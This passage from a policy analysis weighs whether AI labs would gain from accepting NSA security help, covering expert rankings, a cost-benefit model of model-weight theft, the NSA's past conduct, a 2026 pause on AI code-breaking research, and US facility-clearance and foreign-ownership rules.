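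Fourteen experts then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects, and each expert scored each project on the final list from 1 to 5 for importance. To make the numbers reflect the wording of the scoring guide, the researchers converted a 5 into 100 points, a 4 into 10, a 3 into 1, a 2 into 0 and a 1 into −10. They averaged the points for each project.

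Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts on it. To calculate cost-effectiveness, they added one to that count for the new project, multiplied the total by average effort, and divided average importance by the result.

| Project | Importance score | Importance rank | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government intelligence sharing with labs | 46.75 | 2nd | 0.14 |
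| Public-private partnerships for large security investments | 38.50 | 6th | 0.17 |
| Government-supported background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | Outside the top ten | 0.48 |

Intelligence sharing scored within 0.14 points of the top-ranked project, a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI. The published list puts it under the broader heading of information and incident sharing, which combines three similar projects. The experts did not score classified intelligence separately, so their ranking can't show whether they valued a classified briefing more than a quick unclassified warning.

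Personnel vetting did better on cost-effectiveness, with more than three times the score of intelligence sharing. Gekker and colleagues list it tenth, but it came eleventh, because they left out an auditing project that already appeared in their importance list. (For the same reason, the red-team specifications listed second came third.) The score measures value for effort, so a government with few staff to spare might start with vetting. But a lab deciding whether to sign an agreement cares how much it would receive, regardless of the government's effort.

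The exact ranks deserve little weight because a 5 is worth ten times as much as a 4, so a single vote can move a project several places. For example, intelligence sharing would average 46.75 if five of twelve experts gave it a 5, six gave it a 4 and one gave it a 3. If one of those five had given it a 4 instead, the average would drop to 39.25 and intelligence sharing would fall from second place to fifth. It would still be in the top ten, and eleven of the twelve experts in this example would still rate it 4 or higher, so the finding that experts consider it important is more reliable than its exact rank.

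The authors' business interests call for more caution about the result on partnerships than the one on intelligence sharing. Three authors work for Irregular, and two of them are co-founders with equity. The paper's disclosure statement acknowledges that Irregular could profit from public-private partnerships, red-team specifications, audits and security standards, but it doesn't list intelligence sharing or background checks among its examples. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, a separate subject in the paper. RAND gave the disclosure to its peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias, which is a reasonable precaution, but the workshop had already taken place.

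A larger problem for judging the proposed reward is that the experts rated what would improve AI security, but nobody asked them what a lab would pay or promise for it. A high rating therefore doesn't show that labs want the help. Industry supplied half the workshop, but "industry" includes security vendors and other companies besides labs, and the authors don't report how the scores differed by sector.

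### What labs buy instead

OpenAI has hired former intelligence officers, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices, and that Meta requires even senior vice-presidents to get approval before visiting its Superintelligence Lab. Anthropic told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors for insider risks.

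These measures cost money and annoy people who are expensive to hire, so labs are unlikely to adopt them just for show. Some of the worry comes from particular incidents. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a software company that works for the American military.

Private intelligence firms also see a market here. The chief executive of Strider, one such firm, says that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has an interest in companies believing this, and the remark doesn't show that any particular lab is a customer. Still, a lab can pay someone to search public records for links between a foreign state and a supplier or job applicant.

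Labs also collect their own intelligence. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), investigators studying how attackers use AI found that a method they had first documented in November 2025, in a suspected state-sponsored campaign of autonomous attacks, had since spread to every class of attacker they investigated. A lab can learn a lot about hackers who use its model by watching its own service, but much less about an intruder who tries to steal the model's weights without using the public service.

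Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, is weaker evidence than it first appears. The company warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors might pressure its employees. But ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) notes that the risks covered 90 pages and included an "existential risk to humanity". A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors may sue over one it left out. Anthropic's statement that job applicants with false identities had already targeted it is more informative, because a company has less freedom to invent past events than to speculate about future risks.

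Hiring its own security experts could make a lab either more or less interested in government help. A former CIA officer can train staff to recognize a recruitment attempt, so the lab no longer needs an agency to do it. The same officer may also make a classified briefing more useful by knowing which questions to ask and which official to call when something looks wrong. Routine advice probably loses its value once a lab has experienced people, while information that only a state can collect becomes easier to use. A government designing a reward would do better to offer those labs specific intelligence than more training on insider threats.

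This spending doesn't measure how much labs value government help they can't buy. If a lab pays $50 million for guards, investigators and monitoring software, it presumably expects at least that much benefit from them, but it might value an NSA warning at ten times that amount or at almost nothing.

### What the help is worth to one lab

A rough calculation shows what the value depends on. Let *q* be the yearly chance that someone steals a lab's most valuable model when the lab has bought the best protection it can, and *r* the chance when government help is added. *L* is the lab's loss from a theft, and *k* is the yearly cost of taking part. The net value of the help, which is the *b* in the earlier formula for whether a lab signs, is then

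*b* = (*q* − *r*)*L* − *k*

Suppose, for illustration, that the help lowers the annual chance of theft from 10% to 8%, that a theft would cost the lab $20 billion, and that taking part costs $150 million a year. The lower risk would save the lab an expected $400 million a year, or $250 million after subtracting the cost of taking part.

The other rows of the table also use invented figures.

| Lab | Yearly theft risk without and with help | Loss from a theft | Value of lower risk | Cost of taking part | Net yearly value |
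|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 10% and 8% | $20 billion | $400 million | $150 million | $250 million |
| Small lab | 10% and 8% | $2 billion | $40 million | $60 million | −$20 million |
| Small lab with poor defenses | 20% and 15% | $2 billion | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Leading lab with excellent defenses, general help | 3% and 2.5% | $20 billion | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
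| Leading lab with excellent defenses, help against top state attackers | 3% and 1.5% | $20 billion | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |

A small lab has less to lose than a large one, but the cost of taking part doesn't fall in proportion. A lab may need a secure room and a few cleared employees whether it has 200 staff or 5,000. The help can still be worthwhile if a small lab's defenses are poor, because there is more risk to remove. But the lab might get most of the same benefit from a good commercial security firm, so it should count only what the government adds beyond that.

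General advice and network scans would do little to reduce the risk to a lab with excellent defenses, because the attackers who could still get in would mainly be the most capable states. Specific intelligence about those states could reduce the risk more.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that with private investment, labs could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. A lab that is still fixing weaknesses an ordinary criminal could exploit has more urgent needs than a classified briefing. But if the estimates are right, the lab will depend more on the government as it finishes the work it can fund on its own.

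The loss from a theft is hard to estimate. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that individual AI systems had valuations "in the high billions of dollars". With a loss of $8 billion and the other figures unchanged from the first row, the help would be worth only $10 million a year after costs. A system's full value may overstate the loss, because the lab keeps its own copy and can go on selling access to it. The lab loses part of its lead over competitors, which newer models would erode anyway. But a thief who takes research secrets along with the weights could profit from the secrets for much longer, and customers might leave a lab they no longer trust. The loss figure excludes harm to the rest of the country because the lab wouldn't bear most of it.

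Besides paying for rooms and salaries, a lab that takes part needs its engineers to answer questions and its managers to attend meetings, and it may have to show officials parts of its network that it would prefer to keep private. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, warned that labs' voluntary information sharing with the government was already facing hurdles and that the burdens of transparency would grow. For labs that distrust the security agencies, taking part would have a further drawback that is hard to measure in dollars.

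The most uncertain figure is how much the help would reduce a lab's risk. If the loss would be $20 billion, each percentage point of risk is worth $200 million, so a lab with costs of $150 million gains only if the help lowers its risk by more than 0.75 points. Nobody can measure such a difference directly, because telling a yearly risk of 10% from one of 8% with any confidence would take well over a thousand lab-years of records, and only a handful of leading labs exist. Executives will probably judge by examples instead. One warning about an intruder that the lab's own team had missed would make them take the offer more seriously than ten briefings that repeated the news. A trial period could give a lab that experience before it has to decide on any commitments.

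If leakage and doubt about a refusal are each 50%, as in the earlier example, even the favorable first case makes signing worth only $62.5 million more a year. That could cover audits and some extra testing, but it probably wouldn't compensate a leading lab for holding back a major new model for several months.

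## Why AI labs keep security agencies at a distance

A lab that accepts the NSA's help has to pay for secure rooms and staff time. It also has to open up to an agency whose main business is spying and which may later want a say in what the lab researches, and the possible harm from that is harder to estimate.

Labs seldom explain publicly why they are wary of security agencies. Google protested loudly in 2013, and Anthropic and OpenAI objected much more mildly in December 2026. Most of the other reasons given for labs' wariness come from outside critics and anonymous sources, or are guesses about what a sensible company would worry about.

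### An agency that attacks and defends

The NSA protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw in a popular router, it can tell the manufacturer, which makes every owner safer, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on some of them.

In February 2010, after hackers in China had broken into Google's systems, The Washington Post reported that the company was finalizing an agreement for the NSA to help it investigate. In October 2013 the same newspaper reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were secretly copying data from the cables between Google's data centers abroad. The story drew on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Google encrypted the traffic between its users and its servers, but much of the traffic between its data centers was unencrypted. In an NSA sketch, a smiley face marked the point where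 the encryption was removed.

The NSA could already get Google users' data through PRISM, a court-supervised program. The agency denied using overseas collection to get around American legal limits. Google's chief legal officer said the company was outraged at the reported interception of data from its private network, and Google sped up its encryption of the links between its data centers.

No other leading lab has a grievance as well documented as Google's. But it is 13 years old and predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also did not end Google's dealings with the government. The company handles classified data and asked for more threat sharing in 2025.

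Another of the 2013 disclosures matters more to a lab that relies on the NSA's technical advice. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts that the NSA had influenced a standard published by NIST, the federal standards agency. The standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, specified how to generate random numbers for making encryption keys.

The generator relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it used a secret number *s* to produce an output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. Anyone who knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ* could multiply the output point by *d* to get *d*(*sQ*) = *sP*, and so predict everything the generator would produce next. The generator dropped 16 bits of each output, but that left only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Two Microsoft researchers had pointed out the danger in 2007. Nobody has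 publicly proved that the NSA kept such a number, but NIST withdrew the algorithm after the disclosures.

A lab can protect itself against planted weaknesses by accepting only advice it can check. The NSA has little opportunity to plant a weakness in a list of malicious web addresses, but much more in equipment or software it supplies. Independent cryptographers can examine a public standard, which is how the Microsoft researchers found the problem.

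### Flaws that the government keeps to itself

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws. Under the charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from ten departments and agencies. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the same flaw, and how useful the flaw is for spying. If the board can't reach consensus, it votes, and an agency that disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council. The NSA provides the board's secretariat, although the Commerce and Treasury departments also have seats.

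The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage counts trivial and catastrophic flaws equally. According to former officials who spoke to The Washington Post, the agency used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the hacking tool based on the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many users hadn't installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft's president publicly criticized governments for stockpiling flaws.

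An agency could know of a serious weakness in a lab's servers and lawfully say nothing, even while helping the lab in other ways. But a lab that refuses the help runs the same risk and gives up the chance of a private warning.

### How a warning about encryption led to a pause

Labs also have a more recent reason for caution. In 2026 several of them told the government about progress on code-breaking mathematics, and the government asked them to stop.

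Much of the internet relies on mathematical operations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. A bank's website can set up a secret connection with a stranger because nobody knows a practical way to reverse the operations involved. AI models have become good enough at mathematics that they might find one.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private discussions back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

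Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November, according to sources cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. Both developments first became public in the same week, around the start of December.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs |
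| 2 December | The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses in existing cryptography |
| 6 December | Axios describes the NSA's wider role, and Reuters reports the proposed rules |
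| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing technology down |

The NSA's warning on 2 December cited private disclosures from AI companies. Eight technology companies backed it, while the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) found that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. The warning is evidence in the NSA's favor, since the agency could have tried to keep the weaknesses secret for its own use.

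Reuters then reported that, after the pause, the NSA might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The agency also wanted a first look at any significant code-breaking findings, and limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses. It had shared the proposals with AI companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, citing the Times, adds that the agency wanted a small team at each lab to do any further work in close coordination with the NSA.

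VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. "In some ways," he writes, "it's like a secret regulatory regime." He approves of the arrangement but doesn't name the models or explain what legal power the government used.

### What the companies and the NSA admit

Four news outlets reported parts of the story (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*), but they relied heavily on anonymous sources, and the same people may have spoken to more than one outlet. The public statements confirm less than the outlets reported.

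In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the two labs said they had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They objected briefly and indirectly, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's point that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

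Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more comfortable with the NSA's involvement. He said on a podcast that code-breaking was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may complain less in public than in private, but Altman's remarks are still evidence that not every lab resents the agency's involvement.

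The NSA said on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", as Lotz reported, and that the collaboration would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". This broad denial doesn't address whether the agency asked for a pause in cryptography research or drafted the rules. Officials might sincerely think that a halt in one small field doesn't slow technology in general. The NSA seems likely to have asked for the pause, given Altman's remarks and the number of outlets with similar accounts.

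### Whether the pause was justified

There is a good argument for a short pause. If a lab can't yet keep out the most capable states, an unfinished method for breaking encryption is dangerous to leave on its servers. A delay also gives companies time to replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

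The argument weakens as the pause gets longer. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Castro argues that restrictions would leave Americans more exposed because fewer researchers would look for weaknesses. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that big companies and independent experts also think controls would harm national security.

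One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The 90 days refer to the models' general ability, while Anthropic stopped work in only one field, so it doesn't follow that the lab lost two-thirds of its lead.

Labs may learn from the episode to tell the government less, since they volunteered the information and were then asked to stop. As a rough example, suppose a forced halt in a major research program would cost $2 billion for the leading lab in the earlier example, which gained $250 million a year from security help. That gain would disappear if accepting help raised the yearly chance of such a halt by 12.5 percentage points.

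However, the risk of government restrictions is a reason to refuse security help only if accepting help makes them more likely. The officials were worried about what the models could do, and no public account suggests that they asked for the pause as a condition of threat briefings. A lab that refused all security help could get the same request. The government also has other ways to restrict research. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, listed export controls, secrecy orders and prepublication screening among the American powers that could apply to AI, along with the "born secret" doctrine, under which some information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it.

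### What a briefed lab may say

Anyone who gets an American security clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement with no end date. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence also agree to submit related writing for official review before publishing it. These duties apply to the people who attend a briefing, but they affect the whole company.

Suppose a lab's investigators are about to publish a report on hackers who misused its model, and an agency briefs the lab's head of security on the same hackers. The head of security now knows which paragraphs are right but can't say so. If the lab removes a mistaken paragraph, it may reveal something from the briefing. If it publishes details that match the briefing, officials may suspect a leak, and the lab would need dated records to prove the details came from its own logs.

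A public company may also have to tell investors about a theft it learned of in a classified briefing. A 2023 SEC rule gave public companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after deciding that it was material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General could allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety, but the company had to persuade the Justice Department first.

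A lab's own research would normally remain unclassified after a briefing, because Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If the proposed first look at cryptography findings came with government funding or control, it could become less clear whether those findings can be classified. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared losing access to their own work.

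### Foreign customers and employees

A foreign bank or ministry may not want to send its documents to a company that works closely with the NSA. There was some evidence for this after the Snowden disclosures. Germany's government announced in 2014 that it would end a contract with Verizon, an American telecom company. In August 2013, within months of the first leaks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. But American companies went on to dominate the European cloud market.

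Customers also have little reason to think that a lab without NSA help is safer from American surveillance. PRISM showed that the government could compel companies to hand over foreigners' data whether or not they had any partnership with it. A lab with weak security might also expose that data to China. Appearances can still affect sales, though. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. He probably meant access for testing, but a nervous foreign customer could think he meant surveillance.

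Employees have forced changes before. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. They objected to helping the military find targets, which is very different from accepting a warning about fake recruiters. In the cryptography episode, Reuters' sources said researchers were frustrated by the halt in their work. Neither case shows that staff would oppose protection from spies. But Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, and some of its staff may distrust any Pentagon agency.

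### Warnings that a lab doesn't act on

A company that receives a warning can't later claim that it didn't know about the threat. If an agency sends a lab 200 warnings in a year and the lab's engineers promptly deal with 150, a thief could still get in through a weakness described in one of the other 50. An investor's lawyer would then ask for the warning, the date it arrived and the name of whoever put it aside. If the warning was classified, the lab might be unable to show the court why it had seemed unimportant.

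This is an inference about how lawyers might think. Leading labs have asked for more threat intelligence, so the worry evidently hasn't stopped them. Congress dealt with part of the problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which receiving a technical warning did not create a duty to act on it. But Congress gave the law an expiry date, and a private agreement with the NSA couldn't replace it, because it wouldn't bind investors and customers.

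### Arrangements that could reduce the distrust

The middle column of the table separates objections that companies or their staff have made from those that others attribute to them.

| Worry | Who has raised it | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA uses its access to spy | Google, in 2013 | A wall between defenders and collectors |
| Agencies keep software flaws secret | Microsoft, in 2017, and outside critics | Count labs' systems as a reason to disclose |
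| Help turns into supervision | Anthropic and OpenAI, mildly; anonymous sources | Written requests with reasons and an end date |
| Secrecy stops a lab from publishing | Mostly inferred | Dated records of what the lab already knew, and a deadline for reviews |
| Foreign customers leave | Outside forecasters | Publish what the lab shares and what it never shares |
| Staff object | Google employees, over military work | Keep security help separate from military contracts |
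| A lab ignores a warning and is sued | Inferred | Legal protection for reasonable decisions |

The wall would have to let intelligence pass from the NSA's collectors to the defenders, whose warnings would otherwise be little better than a commercial firm's. But data about a lab's network, customers and unreleased models would stay with the defenders unless the lab agreed in writing or a court ordered otherwise. An inspector general could check the access logs.

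The NSA's current structure only begins to separate defense from spying. The menu on the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists the Super Intelligence Security Center under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, separately from Signals Intelligence, but the defensive and spying sides answer to the same director. In 2013 a panel President Obama appointed recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. The government never did so, and in 2016 the NSA merged that branch with its spying branch. It set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

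A civilian contact point would give labs someone other than a security agency to call. The National Science Foundation played a similar role in 1980, when academics feared that the NSA would take over cryptography. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the foundation kept funding the research while coordinating with the NSA. It could not classify material, so it had to send anything that might need classifying to an agency that could. A civilian office today would probably have the same limitation. The labs told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation about their progress in 2026, but they were still asked to pause.

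Rules for agency requests would therefore matter more than who the lab's government contact is. An agency that wants a lab to stop a line of research could be required to make the request in writing and specify the research. The request could expire after 60 days unless a senior official outside the NSA renews it. The lab could appeal to that official, with security-cleared experts advising on the mathematics.

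Voluntary review has a modest precedent in cryptography. The NSA first sought mandatory review of cryptography papers, but a group of officials, academics and industry representatives settled on a voluntary system. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published in Technology's Stories, reports that researchers had submitted 25 papers "without mishap" by 1982. Academics could wait a few weeks for an answer, but a lab whose models work on many problems at once would need one within days, and the NSA would need enough mathematicians to respond that quickly.

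## How a company qualifies for classified help

A lab usually needs a facility clearance to get regular access to American secrets. This clearance is the government's finding that a company may handle classified information. Despite its name, it applies to the company rather than a building, and it depends on who owns and runs the company. A room for storing secrets needs separate approval.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of War, handles these clearances for the Pentagon and many other agencies. It follows rules for government contractors (32 CFR Part 117), which don't easily suit a lab that only wants briefings to protect its own models.

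### Finding a sponsor

A company can't apply for its own clearance. Under the current rule, a government contracting office or a cleared company has to sponsor it (eCFR, *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, as of July 2026). The sponsor can act before awarding a contract if the company needs classified information to bid. Jones writes in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruiting site for cleared workers, that a sponsoring company doesn't need any particular level of clearance.

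This weakens facility clearances as a reward. The NSA could decline to sponsor an outsider, but a defense contractor could sponsor the company instead if it wanted to use the company's model in classified work.

The sponsor also has to show that the company needs classified information to meet a legitimate government requirement. Officials check that the company has a genuine need to see secrets while performing a classified contract, according to the DCSA briefing *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025). Jones lists the lack of an obvious need among DCSA's five main reasons for rejecting sponsorships in 2022.

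A lab under attack could clearly use secret warnings, but that is the lab's need rather than the government's. A willing agency could probably get around this, because the rule covers agreements as well as contracts. The NSA could sign a security partnership with a lab, state in it that the government needs advanced models kept safe, and sponsor the lab on that basis. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 supports this argument but doesn't settle it, because it orders partnerships without mentioning facility clearances.

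### Paperwork and key managers

When DCSA accepts a sponsorship, it emails the company. The company has 20 days from that email to submit its governance documents, a chart of its owners, a list of its key managers and a form about foreign interests. It has 45 days from the same email to submit the managers' fingerprints and requests for background investigations.

Jones reports that DCSA receives 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. A common mistake is to send a chart of the company's staff instead of one showing the companies above it, up to whoever controls the ultimate parent. An AI lab with a nonprofit parent, several classes of shares and a dozen investment funds should probably start drawing that chart before it has a sponsor.

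The company must exist under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest and lawful business. It also needs three cleared officials: a senior management official, a facility security officer and a senior official for insider threats. One person can hold more than one of these posts. The security officer and the insider threat official must be US citizens, and in practice the senior manager must be one too, because noncitizens can't ordinarily get a clearance. LawAI studied how the government could call on outside AI experts in a crisis and warns that citizenship requirements exclude a significant portion of the experts working in America.

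DCSA decides which other executives and directors need clearances. An investor with a veto over important decisions can count as a key manager. If DCSA agrees, the board can pass a resolution that excludes a particular person from all classified information, so a lab with a foreign co-founder can still qualify. But if that co-founder runs the lab's computing, the resolution keeps the warnings from someone who badly needs them.

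### How long it takes

DCSA doesn't publish an average time for the whole process, but figures exist for parts of it.

| Step | Time in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Company submits its documents | Within 20 days |
| Key managers submit forms and fingerprints | Within 45 days |
| New Secret clearance for a manager | 197 days on average |
| New Top Secret clearance for a manager | 243 days on average |
| Approval of a classified computer system | 64 days on average |
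| Accreditation of a secure facility | 12 to 18 months, by industry's account |

The clearance averages come from ClearanceJobs, and the last two rows come from ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), which record a March meeting between officials and contractors. If a lab's managers have no clearances, begin the process on day 45 and wait the average time, the lab will qualify after about eight months at Secret level or nine and a half months at Top Secret.

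A lab can shorten the clearance process by appointing people who already hold clearances. Recently departed intelligence officers can also help, but Jones notes that anyone whose clearance lapsed more than 24 months ago has to start again. DCSA can also grant an interim facility clearance at its discretion.

In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) set a goal of vetting 90 percent of companies within 14 days of receiving their package and the rest within 30. Meeting that goal would shorten the process, but it wouldn't by itself speed up the managers' personal clearances, which take most of the time. The plan also relies on a new computer system that DCSA wants fully running by the end of fiscal 2027, but Jones, citing congressional auditors, writes that the part for facility clearances isn't due until fiscal 2028.

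The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending, so half a dozen AI labs would add little to its work. If the government wanted to clear the labs quickly, it would help more to process the personal clearances of a few dozen managers first.

### Somewhere to read the secrets

A newly cleared company needs separate approval from DCSA before it can store classified material at its office. The most sensitive intelligence also requires a specially approved room, called a SCIF.

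A lab can receive classified material without first building its own secure site. Jones reports that about 5,000 cleared facilities, or 40 percent of the total, hold no classified material on site. Their staff can read it at an agency or at another company's secure site. A reading room in a government building is probably enough for a lab that expects one briefing a month, but the trip would soon become a nuisance for a security team that needs classified warnings every day.

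A small lab may be able to rent secure space and computers instead of building its own. Congress has authorized a pilot program in which small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's shared systems, according to the ISOO minutes.

### Foreign owners and other foreign interests

A lab can have American managers, a sponsor and a secure room and still not qualify because of its investors. DCSA looks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), which exists when a foreign person, company or government has enough power over a business to endanger secrets or disrupt classified work. The definition Kitzman gives counts this power "whether or not exercised", so a lab can be under FOCI even if the investor has never used it.

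The company discloses its foreign connections on Standard Form 328 (SF 328). These include foreign loans, contracts and income as well as shares, since all of them can give someone influence over the company. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, notes that a company must report a major foreign contract that would bring in substantial revenue. In the ISOO minutes, a contractors' representative complained that the question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination. Answering it would be even harder for a lab with business customers in a hundred countries. Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days, which leading labs may have to do often because they raise money often.

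DCSA then considers together the factors listed in the eCFR, such as the size of the foreign stake, whether a foreign government owns any of it, the record of espionage against American targets, and the sensitivity of the information the company would see. No percentage of foreign ownership automatically disqualifies a company. Instead, DCSA chooses a remedy based mainly on how much control the foreign owner has.

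| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy | What the owners give up |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to choose a director, and no right to a seat | Board resolution | Very little: the board certifies each year that the foreign owner has no access to secrets |
| A right to board representation, but no effective control | Security control agreement | Some privacy and influence: at least one cleared, independent American joins the board |
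| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | The foreign owner keeps a voice on the board but can't have a majority |
| Effective ownership or control, where DCSA wants the owner kept out of management | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Nearly all control: cleared Americans cast the foreign owner's votes |

Unless it is exempt, a company under a special security agreement also needs a finding that its access serves the national interest before it can see Top Secret and certain other highly sensitive information. A company under a proxy agreement doesn't need this finding. Its foreign owner still receives the profits and may keep a say over a few major events, such as a merger, a bankruptcy or the sale of most of the company's assets. In a voting trust, the owner also hands over legal title to the shares.

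Everything below the first row of the table requires extra administration. The board forms a permanent security committee of cleared directors, which reports to DCSA every year. The company writes one plan to separate its communications from the foreign owner's and another to keep foreign employees away from secrets, using special badges, escorts and separate work areas. An ordinary defense contractor may find this tolerable, but an AI lab where researchers of twenty nationalities share code and desks would have to reorganize part of its office.

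When foreign influence comes from something other than ownership, DCSA can ask the company to change a loan, reduce its dependence on foreign income, or separate the unit that does classified work. Separation suits a company that builds a secret product for the Pentagon, but it works badly for threat briefings because the engineers guarding the lab's main servers, who most need the warning, would be outside the separated unit.

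Some labs will face an ownership review even if they never seek access to classified information. DoD (2024) set out a policy of reviewing who owns certain military contractors. According to Kitzman, the policy applies to contracts worth more than $5 million and exempts commercial contracts. A lab that already has to disclose its investors to sell the Pentagon a custom model gives up less by disclosing them again for a clearance.

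### A Gulf fund with 12 percent

Suppose an American lab sells 12 percent of its shares to a Gulf state's sovereign wealth fund. The lab's founders choose four of its seven directors. The fund gets no board seat, no veto and no contract with the lab.

A board resolution would probably be enough. The board would identify the fund and its shares, and certify that the lab can keep the fund away from classified information. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the similar example of a British citizen who owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock and can't appoint a director. But DCSA might want more when the investor is a foreign government's fund rather than a private investor from a close ally.

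The lab should also check how it elects directors. Under cumulative voting, each shareholder can cast all its votes for one candidate, so an investor needs just over 1/(*N* + 1) of the votes to be sure of winning one of *N* seats. With seven seats, the threshold is 12.5 percent, and the fund falls just short. If the lab enlarged its board to nine, the threshold would drop to 10 percent. The fund could then elect a director without buying another share, and a board resolution would no longer be suitable.

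If the fund negotiates a board seat, it still doesn't control the lab, so the likely remedy is a security control agreement. This requires the lab to add an outside director, a cleared American with no previous connection to the lab or the fund. If the fund's director and the outside director both take new seats, the board grows from seven to nine, and the founders' four votes are no longer a majority. The founders could keep their majority by giving both directors existing seats, but two non-founders would have to leave the board.

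The fund's director could still vote on the budget and the next chief executive, but could not sit on the security committee or see a classified briefing. The agreement does not limit which secrets the lab's cleared staff may see. For a rich lab the administrative expense is minor, and the founders would probably worry far more about losing the majority.

If the lab already has a clearance when it offers the fund a seat, it has to report the change. DCSA can leave the clearance in effect while the two sides negotiate in good faith, or suspend it until the agreement is ready. If the fund also rents the lab a large data center, DCSA might see the lease as a separate source of influence and ask for changes to it.

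### Foreign money in the leading labs

The invented 12 percent stake is close to that of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that owned about 11 percent of OpenAI at the end of 2025. MGX, a state-backed fund from Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, also owns shares in Anthropic. SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026, so xAI's investors became shareholders in a much larger company.

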